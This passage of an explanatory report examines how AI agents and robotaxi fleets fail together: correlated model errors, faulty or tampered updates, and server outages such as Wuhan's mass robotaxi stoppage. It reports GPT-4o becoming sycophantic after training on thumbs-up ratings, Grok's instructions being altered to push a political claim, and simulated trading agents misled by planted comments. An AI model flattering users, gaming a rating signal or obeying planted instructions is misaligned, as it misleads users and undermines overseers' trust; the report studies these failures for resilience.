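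Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups and took the majority answer in each. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48 programs. The majority answer is still wrong when two of the three programs make the same mistake. No group failed more than 419 times, which is the number of cases with the shared mistake.

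None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test later failed. A buyer would have done better with Codex alone than with a random mix of tools, though it took a million tests to show this. The experiment covers only one specification and one attempt per combination of tool, model and language, so a repeat might well rank the tools differently.

### Agents in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, report the result that most undermines the hope of avoiding shared mistakes by buying from several companies. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. Part of a model's trading responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price toward that value. They estimated this part for each model, subtracted it, and measured how strongly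 the remainders correlated between pairs of models.

The more capable two models were, the more correlated their remainders were. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference. Two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. On average, the correlation was high enough that even an unlimited number of traders drawn from all seven models would together still have had about half the variance of a single trader.

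If this holds in general, a country that splits its agents among the three best developers will get less independence than it expects, and each new generation of models will reduce that independence further. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even across companies. Better models may still fail together less often, because they also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the higher correlation.

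The evidence that the company doesn't matter is weak, however. The paper's list of models has two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. And the remainders are not all mistakes, since two good traders who read the same analyst's report might sensibly react the same way.

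Ross and colleagues also simulated a market with a single asset whose true value they controlled. Each run mixed agents based on one model with "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. When the agents had accurate information, tracking error fell as agents replaced more of the noise traders.

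Every agent then received the same eight misleading comments in each round, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. In a market of only agents, tracking error rose to 5–7 times its level with noise traders alone. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of trades moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

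This is good evidence that agents with the same bad information can do more harm than traders with no information. It is weaker evidence about shared errors of judgement, because the comments told the agents what to do. No run combined models from different companies, so the effect of mixing vendors is untested. All three models tested did badly, so a mixture might not have been much better.

A simulated market may also be a poor guide to how agents behave in other work. In a real market, some traders would notice the wrong price and profit by correcting it. An agent that writes code can run tests to check its work, and one that books a hotel doesn't move a price that every other agent is watching. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same patterns appear elsewhere.

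### What a second vendor changes

The benefit of adding a second vendor depends on the cause of the failure:

| Cause of failure | Does a second vendor help? |
|---|---|
| A bad update | Yes, because each vendor updates only its own units |
| A server outage | Yes, unless both vendors rely on the same cloud provider |
| Unauthorised orders | Yes, unless the intruder gets into both vendors' systems |
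| A flaw in one developer's model | Yes, if the second vendor uses another developer's model |
| Errors learned from the same public data | Partly |
| Cases that are hard for every model | Little |
| False information that reaches every agent | Probably little |

The earlier arithmetic for ten independent vendors therefore fits the first three rows much better than the last three. Ghanem makes a similar division. A different vendor usually uses a different training procedure, and perhaps a model with a different ancestry, but typically trains on much of the same data. Ancestry can also be hard to check. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

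Using a second vendor still gives some protection against errors of judgement. Chen's figure fell from 0.80 for repeated answers by one model to 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. In his tests, groups of three different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best model. None of these experiments tested driving software. Robotaxi companies collect much of their own road data, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of language models, but a badly marked lane closure could be hard for all of their systems to handle.

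Buyers can also test how similar models are instead of counting brands. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares the writing of 38 models by measuring how well two models' answers compress together. Answers that share more structure compress better. Pairs of models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, even after adjusting for ability and for similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen to have less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou have not yet tried the method on agents that use tools.

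## Faulty and tampered updates

The mistakes described so far were in the model before anyone used it, but an update can put a new fault into a fleet that was working well the day before. The vendor sometimes makes an error, or an intruder or employee alters the update.

### What a vendor can change

A vendor can change three things about an AI agent: its program code, its model's weights, and its standing instructions. The program code is the ordinary software around the model that controls which tools the agent can use and what it keeps in memory. The vendor changes the weights by training the model further.

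Instruction changes can spread fastest because there may be nothing to install. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, those servers usually add the instructions to every request, so a new version takes effect with each user's next request. Some products instead keep the instructions in a program on the user's computer, so a change has to wait for the next software release.

New weights take longer to deploy because the vendor has to load them onto every server that runs the model. They can also affect other companies' fleets if those companies rent the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance study, reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

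### From writing to withdrawal

An ordinary software update goes through seven steps, and something can go wrong at each:

| Step | What happens | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An engineer edits code or instructions, or retrains the model | A mistake, or an edit that nobody else has approved |
| Testing | The vendor runs automatic checks and tries the change on its own staff | A fault that the tests never trigger |
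| Signing | The vendor builds the finished file and adds a digital signature | Anything an intruder added before the signature |
| Release | The vendor's servers offer the file to the fleet | A fault that reaches everyone at once, if there is no staged release |
| Installation | Each unit checks the signature and loads the file | Any fault in a correctly signed file |
| Observation | The vendor watches for crashes and complaints | A fault too small or too quiet to notice |
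| Withdrawal | The vendor restores the old version | Damage already done, and units that can no longer connect |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of the vendor's secret key can produce. It shows that an update file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the file works. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects its update files from tampering, but the file that caused its 2024 failure was genuine.

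An edit to instructions on a server can skip several of these steps because it needs no build or installation. Catching a bad edit before release therefore depends mostly on testing and on a second person reading it.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-documented bad update hit ordinary computers rather than AI agents. CrowdStrike sells software that runs on its customers' machines and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Despite that small share, the disruption was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

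The file contained new patterns for the software to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), patterns of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about the computer's activity, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because every earlier pattern and all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never read that entry. Four earlier patterns had worked normally. One of the patterns released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value in the 21st place. When the program tried to read the missing entry, the whole computer crashed, because the program runs in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because the tool was also designed for 21 entries.

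CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the pattern files as configuration data, not code, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists staged release and more customer control among the safeguards it still had to add for them. A customer who had stayed a version behind could still receive the faulty file. An AI vendor could easily make the same mistake with standing instructions, which also look like harmless text.

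The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Only machines online during those 78 minutes received it, and it reached about 109,000 of the affected machines per minute on average.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. A crashed computer would restart, load the bad file and often crash again before it could download the good one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to delete the file on each machine, and some machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. The number of Windows machines in contact with CrowdStrike took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

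If the software in a fleet of robotaxis crashed on startup, a technician might likewise have to visit every car. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers is much easier to restore.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

A faulty update can be harder to notice when it doesn't cause a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

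OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The new version did well in most tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It released the version anyway, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

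This case shows a weakness of staged release, because real users tried the model first and the trial still missed the fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn them, so the trial couldn't catch a fault that improved those ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Instructions are easy to change, which makes a bad edit dangerous but also made editing them the quickest means of repair.

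### Claude Code, spring 2026

The clearest case in a working AI agent is more recent. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and edits software for its users, and in March and April 2026 many of them complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the model's weights:

| What changed | Released | Undone | Effect |
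|---|---|---|---|
| A default setting, to shorten the model's reasoning | 4 March | 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Program code, with a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Standing instructions, to shorten its answers | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one set of tests |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Users could turn it back up, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. Changing a default therefore changes how most of a fleet behaves, even when users can override it.

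The bug came from an attempt to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it at every turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

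The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic found the loss only after removing instructions line by line and running a broader set of tests.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Many of its staff were also using a different version from the public's. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files, which showed the agent doing less research before it edited code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers.

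One user can hardly detect a change of this size. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. A user who gives it 100 tasks before the change and 100 after would expect 80 successes and then 77, but chance alone typically moves each count by about four. The user would need roughly 1,500 tasks both before and after the change for the gap to be twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. A vendor with a large fleet handles that many tasks very quickly, but it has to know which ones succeeded.

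### Grok's instructions, 2025

An instruction change can do much more than lower a test score. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples including questions about a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

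In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process, but xAI did not name the person or explain how they did it. The remarks stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

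If xAI's account is right, this was a hijack, since someone without authority used the vendor's own controls. Only xAI has vouched for that account. The quick discovery is weak evidence that the public would catch other unauthorised edits, because the answers this one produced were so conspicuous.

xAI had already had a warning in February, when an employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. Users could read Grok's instructions at the time, and xAI reversed the change after they pointed it out.

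In July Grok's instructions changed again, this time by accident. A code update restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours, and Grok posted replies with Nazi references (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Grok's team blamed a few lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reviewing every edit to the instructions might not have prevented this, because the engineers had edited the code.

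### SolarWinds, 2020

Outsiders can tamper with updates too. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their computer networks. Intruders gained access to the process that turns Orion's source code into a finished program and inserted malicious code there. SolarWinds found no sign of it in the source code, so engineers who reviewed only the source would have missed it. Between March and June 2020, customers received the tampered versions as ordinary updates from SolarWinds.

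Many more organisations received the code than were hacked. SolarWinds notified about 33,000 customers and told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 might have installed it (Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). The company later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a White House official's slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and about 100 private organisations. On either count, the intruders hacked well under 1% of the possible 18,000.

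That share is small largely because the intruders chose few targets, not because any defence stopped them. They activated the code on only a handful of networks, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds also found that some of the 18,000 could not have been affected.

SolarWinds learned of the tampering only in December 2020, about nine months after the first affected update, when it was warned by FireEye, a security company investigating a break-in at its own company. SolarWinds released repaired versions within days, but these could not recover information the intruders had already taken.

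### LiteLLM, March 2026

AI vendors also install updates to software written by others. LiteLLM is free software that lets programs use models from many companies through one interface, and some toolkits for building agents include it. Developers download it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, a public library of Python software.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, wrote that a compromised security scanner had exposed the credentials their project uses to publish releases. Nobody had altered the main source code. The tampered versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them and sent these to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people who had never chosen LiteLLM might also be affected, because other software, such as an agent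 toolkit, could have installed it.

Published figures for the LiteLLM compromise disagree. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads and 2 hours 32 minutes from the upload until PyPI blocked the files. Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's count would fit a 40-minute exposure only if demand was unusually high, because it would mean nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, when LiteLLM normally has about 1,700. Over PyPI's longer period, the count comes to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the download service and its figures are consistent with each other. Neither download count equals the number of victims, because one automated system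 may download the same component many times.

PyPI estimated from its own figures that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations take the newest version automatically. Users who had specified an older version were not affected, nor were users of LiteLLM's official packaged edition, which fixes the exact version of each component. PyPI now suggests that developers wait before installing a new release, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have avoided this attack, but it can delay an urgent security fix unless the developer makes an exception.

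Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, followed by 12 from other users. The maintainers replaced their credentials, paused releases and published a clean version on 30 March. Anyone who had installed a tampered version still had to replace every password and key on the affected computer, because the attackers would keep their copies even after the software was deleted.

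### Speed, detection and repair

| Case | First release to withdrawal | Who or what revealed it | What withdrawal could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Crashing computers | Machines already down |
| GPT-4o | About 5 days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | Advice that users had followed |
| Claude Code | 4 to 34 days | Users' complaints | Poor work already delivered |
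| Grok, May 2025 | Hours | Users of X | Replies that people had read |
| SolarWinds | About 9 months | FireEye | Break-ins and stolen information |
| LiteLLM | 40 minutes to 2.5 hours | An outside researcher | Stolen passwords and keys |

In every case, users received the change through a channel they already trusted, and the change had either passed the vendor's checks or bypassed them. How long the fault lasted depended mostly on how easy it was to notice. CrowdStrike's file reached hundreds of times as many machines as the SolarWinds code did, but CrowdStrike withdrew it within 78 minutes because the crashes were obvious.

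Releasing an update slowly therefore works much better against some faults than others. A three-day pause between stages would have been more than enough time to catch CrowdStrike's crash. It would not have helped with SolarWinds, where the malicious code went unnoticed for months, and would probably have helped little with Claude Code's shorter reasoning. Waiting also helps only if somebody else checks the update in the meantime. If every LiteLLM user had waited three days, the attack would have harmed nobody in that time, but researchers who scan new files would have had to find it without help from users.

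Outsiders raised the alarm in at least half of these cases. This is a problem for personal agents such as Muse, which do much of their work in private accounts that no researcher can inspect. Grok's odd replies were public, so anyone could compare them, but a user who receives one strange booking from a private agent has no easy way to learn that thousands of others did too.

Repairing agents on the vendor's servers also takes more than restoring the old version. If Muse's 2.5 million daily users each used it once a day at evenly spread times, about 135,000 would use it during a fault as long as CrowdStrike's. Meta could restore the old version for all of them at once, but somebody would then have to check each account for what the agent had bought, sent or deleted, much as technicians had to repair crashed computers one by one in 2024.

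## Fleets that stop when the vendor's servers fail

A fleet can stop even when nobody has changed its software. If the units rely on the vendor's servers while they work, a fault in those servers or the network connecting to them affects every working unit at once. A personal software agent such as Muse stops because its model runs on the servers. A robotaxi carries its own model and could keep driving, so its designers have to decide what it should do when it loses contact.

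### What a car does when the link goes quiet

A robotaxi's link to the back end carries bookings and requests for help, and lets staff see where the car is, speak to the passengers and call the car back. None of these functions steers the car from moment to moment, but an operator has good reason not to let a car carry passengers for long when no human can reach it.

The car and the server typically exchange short messages at regular intervals. If none arrives within a set time, the car's software treats the link as lost. A tunnel, a broken aerial or a failed data centre can cause this, and the software can't distinguish between them. Engineers therefore need one response that suits every cause, usually a minimal-risk stop.

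The simplest way to stop is to brake in the lane, which depends least on systems in the car that may themselves be faulty. Pulling over, as Waymo's cars do, is better for traffic, but it requires working sensors, time and an empty space at the roadside. On an elevated expressway with no hard shoulder, the nearest space could be kilometres away.

### One stopped car and a hundred

Stopping is a sensible rule when only one car fails, because other drivers can go round it, someone from the company can phone the passenger, and a technician can come to move it. Kim (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports the view of the Chinese technology site 36Kr that stopping can be the right response for each car and still endanger a whole city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

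Some of the harm grows in proportion to the number of stopped cars. If each has a 1% chance of being hit from behind, a hundred of them will lead to one collision on average. Other harm grows faster than the number of cars. For example, two cars stopped side by side can block a road that either one alone would have left open.

Rescue also takes longer when many cars stop at once. Suppose a hypothetical operator has ten roadside crews in a city, and each crew needs half an hour per car, including the drive. If one car stops, its passenger waits half an hour at most. If a hundred stop, the crews need ten rounds and the last passenger waits five hours, or longer if the crews get stuck in the jam.

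### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese internet company Baidu, began driverless commercial rides in Wuhan in August 2022. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped in traffic. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers out with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, police said that they suspected a system failure and that nobody was hurt. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped.

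Press accounts give more detail than the police did. The fullest, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, reports that the cars lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot.

| | Police | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Suspected system failure, under investigation | Lost communication with Baidu's cloud |
| Number of cars | "Numerous"; one officer said at least 100 | About 80 to 100 |
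| Harm | No injuries | Several rear-end collisions |
| Passengers | Got out safely | Some stranded, one for nearly two hours |

The two columns are compatible because a car can be hit from behind without anyone getting hurt. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) mentions online videos of such collisions.

The cause is less certain. ifeng names no source for its report of a lost connection. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that experts called a similar explanation likely. The best direct evidence is a passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which says that on the night of the stoppage an Apollo Go agent blamed a network fault. These accounts broadly agree, but none comes from anyone known to have examined the servers.

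A crashed server, a telecoms failure or a bad update to the back end could each cause a lost link. The reports describe stopped cars only in Wuhan, although Baidu had launched the service in about 20 Chinese cities. This suggests the fault was in something that served only Wuhan, such as a regional server or network, rather than in the driving model.

Some passengers got help much faster than others. The passenger in FintecDaily's account saw an on-screen message to stay belted in and expect staff within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, was offered a refund and walked away. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, and the system hung up each time. That passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service and then waited a long time for rescuers, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).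 Police eventually rescued the passenger who had spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

This pattern looks more like an overloaded call centre than one that was out of service. An emergency line that can handle one stopped car can fail when many stop, because everybody calls at once. Internet Info Agency reports that the app made things worse by showing trips as normal.

The car doors opened, but Reuters reported that some passengers hesitated to get out. Their hesitation was reasonable on a fast ring road at night. The police statement that everyone left safely is therefore little evidence of how dangerous the wait was.

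### Four months off the road

Apollo Go suspended all rides in Wuhan on 1 April. Chinese regulators then stopped issuing new driverless-vehicle permits nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, so a fault in one vendor's fleet also kept its rivals from getting new permits. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that permits were available again.

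Baidu restored its own service city by city. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (Wang Tiemei, 2026) reports that by late June it was running normally in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei. In Wuhan, people could order cars again in three districts from early August, about four months after the stoppage. FintecDaily found that users completed trips in one of these districts but waited a long time in another without getting a car.

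That restart may have been more tentative than it looked. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (27 November 2026) cites a local authority as saying that Apollo Go was still doing road tests in one Wuhan development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. Baidu left Wuhan out of the robotaxi progress it reported for the third quarter.

On 2 April a city transport official promised that the findings of an inquiry would be made public. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had not disclosed the specific cause or the repairs, and Huxiu's November article gives no cause either. Since 18 August, Baidu's terms of service have listed network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a car.

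Waymo's recall filings let other companies check whether their cars have the same defect. Because of Baidu's silence about Wuhan, its competitors can't make the same check, and neither can a city deciding how many driverless cars to allow.

### China's rule on coping without help

China's industry ministry had published a draft safety standard for automated driving in February 2026, before the stoppage, and officials finished the version for approval on 16 June. Wang Tiemei reports that this version allowed remote assistance but forbade a driving system to depend on it to drive. If communication became unstable or remote help failed, the car had to respond properly on its own, for example by slowing down and pulling over.

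Regulators approved the final standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It is mandatory for cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not a human must be ready to take over, but it excludes automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and the standard sets out when the vehicle must begin a minimal-risk stop and how it must carry it out. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance.

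If companies comply, this rule should prevent the worst part of the Wuhan failure, which was cars stopped in live lanes. It does less to limit how many cars stop. A hundred cars that follow the rule still need a hundred safe places to pull over, and their passengers still call the same emergency line.

Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies that test or demonstrate driverless cars there to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide produced with language models. Its compiler warns that it is not authoritative.

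Shanghai's loosest ratio would require 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 working cars, whereas Waymo reported about 70 helpers for a fleet of that size. The jobs may differ, but the gap shows how expensive it would be to employ enough people for a day when every car needs help. Extra remote staff also couldn't help if the connection they use to reach the cars failed.

### San Francisco, December 2025

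Waymo also had a mass stoppage, three months before the one in Wuhan, although its servers hadn't failed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

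Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars had to wait, or for how long.

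A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten helpers each answer two requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive per minute, the helpers keep up and cars wait only seconds. If demand rises to 40, less than triple, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will sit at its junction for ten minutes. The wait keeps rising for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

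Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The checks made sense when few cars would request confirmation at the same time. Waymo kept them as the fleet grew, and the first very large power cut exposed the problem of many cars requesting confirmation at once.

Waymo's working link to its cars made recovery much easier than it seems to have been in Wuhan. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. If Baidu's cars lost their connection, Baidu could not have sent them an order to pull over.

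Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively without asking a helper. China's local-fallback rule takes the same approach, which is probably right, since hiring enough helpers for the worst day would cost far more. But the update also removes a human check from the whole fleet at once, so no helper will be there to catch any flaw in how the cars now handle dark junctions.

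### Agents with nothing to fall back on

A hosted software agent can't move to a safe stopping point once its vendor's servers fail. If Meta's servers failed, every Muse agent would stop wherever it was in its task. On the earlier rough estimate of Muse's use, an outage would interrupt about 17,000 tasks at once and prevent roughly 100,000 more from starting each hour.

Most interrupted tasks are only delayed, so this kind of stoppage is milder than a robotaxi's. Tasks with several steps in the outside world can cause more trouble. An agent may have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. Worse, the servers may have failed after the payment but before the agent recorded it, so the agent pays again when it restarts. The standard fix is to give each payment a unique number so that the seller can reject a repeat, but this works only with sellers that check the number.

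Restarting can also cause a second outage. If every agent reconnects and retries its unfinished work in the same minute, the servers get much more than their normal load just as they are recovering. Engineers usually avoid this by making each agent wait a random time before it tries again.

An outage at one of the three model providers behind most agent deployments stops agents sold under many brands, perhaps including the one a business keeps as a backup.

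### How stopped cars can break up a city

The Wuhan stoppage raised the question of how many cars have to stop before a city's traffic comes to a standstill. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues had already tried to answer it for Manhattan in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019). They were studying hacking, but their model starts when the cars stop and doesn't depend on the cause, so it applies equally well to a server failure.

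The simulation modelled a three-lane road on which drivers followed one another and changed lanes by standard rules, then froze some of the cars at random. Whether traffic stopped completely depended on the number of frozen cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road. The frozen cars blocked the road when they happened to line up across every lane with no gap big enough to drive through.

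The chance of this follows from geometry. On a two-lane road, two frozen cars in different lanes close the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car then can't weave between them. If a road is L metres long and the cars stop at random places, the chance that a particular pair closes it is:

q = (14 ÷ L) × (2 − 14 ÷ L)

With n frozen cars in each lane there are n × n such pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives:

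Chance that the road is blocked = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × n)

For a two-lane road one kilometre long, q is about 2.8%, and the formula gives:

| Stopped cars in each lane | Pairs | Chance that the road is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 22% |
| 6 | 36 | 64% |
| 12 | 144 | 98% |

Doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of pairs, so a road goes quickly from probably open to almost certainly closed. The pairs aren't independent, since each car belongs to several of them. But the general formula, which covers any number of lanes, matched the simulations very closely and also matched recorded positions of real drivers.

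Vivek and colleagues then calculated this chance for every street on a map of Manhattan, using its length and number of lanes, and closed each street at random with that probability. Up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, people almost anywhere could still reach a hospital or fire station. At about 13, the largest group of junctions that drivers could still travel between had shrunk to about the size of the second largest, which means that the city had split into disconnected areas. Above 20, nearly every road was blocked.

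The threshold of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or about 30% of those present in medium traffic. At rush hour a smaller share is enough because more cars are on the road. The four largest carmakers each had around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, if every car from one of them stopped at rush hour, the chance that the city would split would be more than 40%. If every car from two of them stopped, about 20% of all cars, the chance would be over 95%.

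Some of the model's simplifications overstate the disruption. It assumes that nobody tows a stopped car, pushes it aside or drives round it on the pavement, so the results describe only the first moments after a stoppage. Other simplifications understate the disruption. The street-map calculation leaves out the queues that build up behind a stopped car, and in a separate simulation with moving traffic, cars slowed down well before the threshold was reached. The calculation also ignores junctions. Vivek and colleagues estimated that this makes almost no difference when cars stop at random places, but in San Francisco the cars stopped because the traffic lights were dark, so the blockages formed at junctions.

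They also had no real event to test the model against. New York's accident records showed at most about 30 accidents at once. Wuhan had roughly three times as many stopped cars, still far too few to test the threshold. Apollo Go's service area there was 3,000 square kilometres, so a hundred cars is one for every 30 square kilometres. At the threshold density, those cars would have filled less than 8 kilometres of lane.

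No robotaxi fleet is yet large enough to split a big city in this way. In the model, more than 95% of Manhattan's streets stayed open when fewer than about 2,500 cars stopped, although in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Waymo's 4,488 cars are spread over several cities, and FintecDaily puts the leading Chinese fleets at somewhat over 1,000 cars each. In Wuhan, a hundred stopped cars were enough to cause ordinary traffic jams by obstructing a few important roads.

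The margin is shrinking, however. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and divides them equally among eight cities, each city will have 2,500. Not all of them would be on the road at once, but a smaller city could probably tolerate fewer stopped cars than Manhattan.

Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks of equal size, losing one would stop 5% of the cars, and the chance of splitting the city would be below 10%. Separate networks would also help a robotaxi company if they didn't all depend on the same servers.

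The fleets that are already large are private cars from the big manufacturers. A server failure would not stop these cars, because a private car needs little from the manufacturer's servers while it is moving. Stopping them would take a bad update or an order sent to every car over the command channel.

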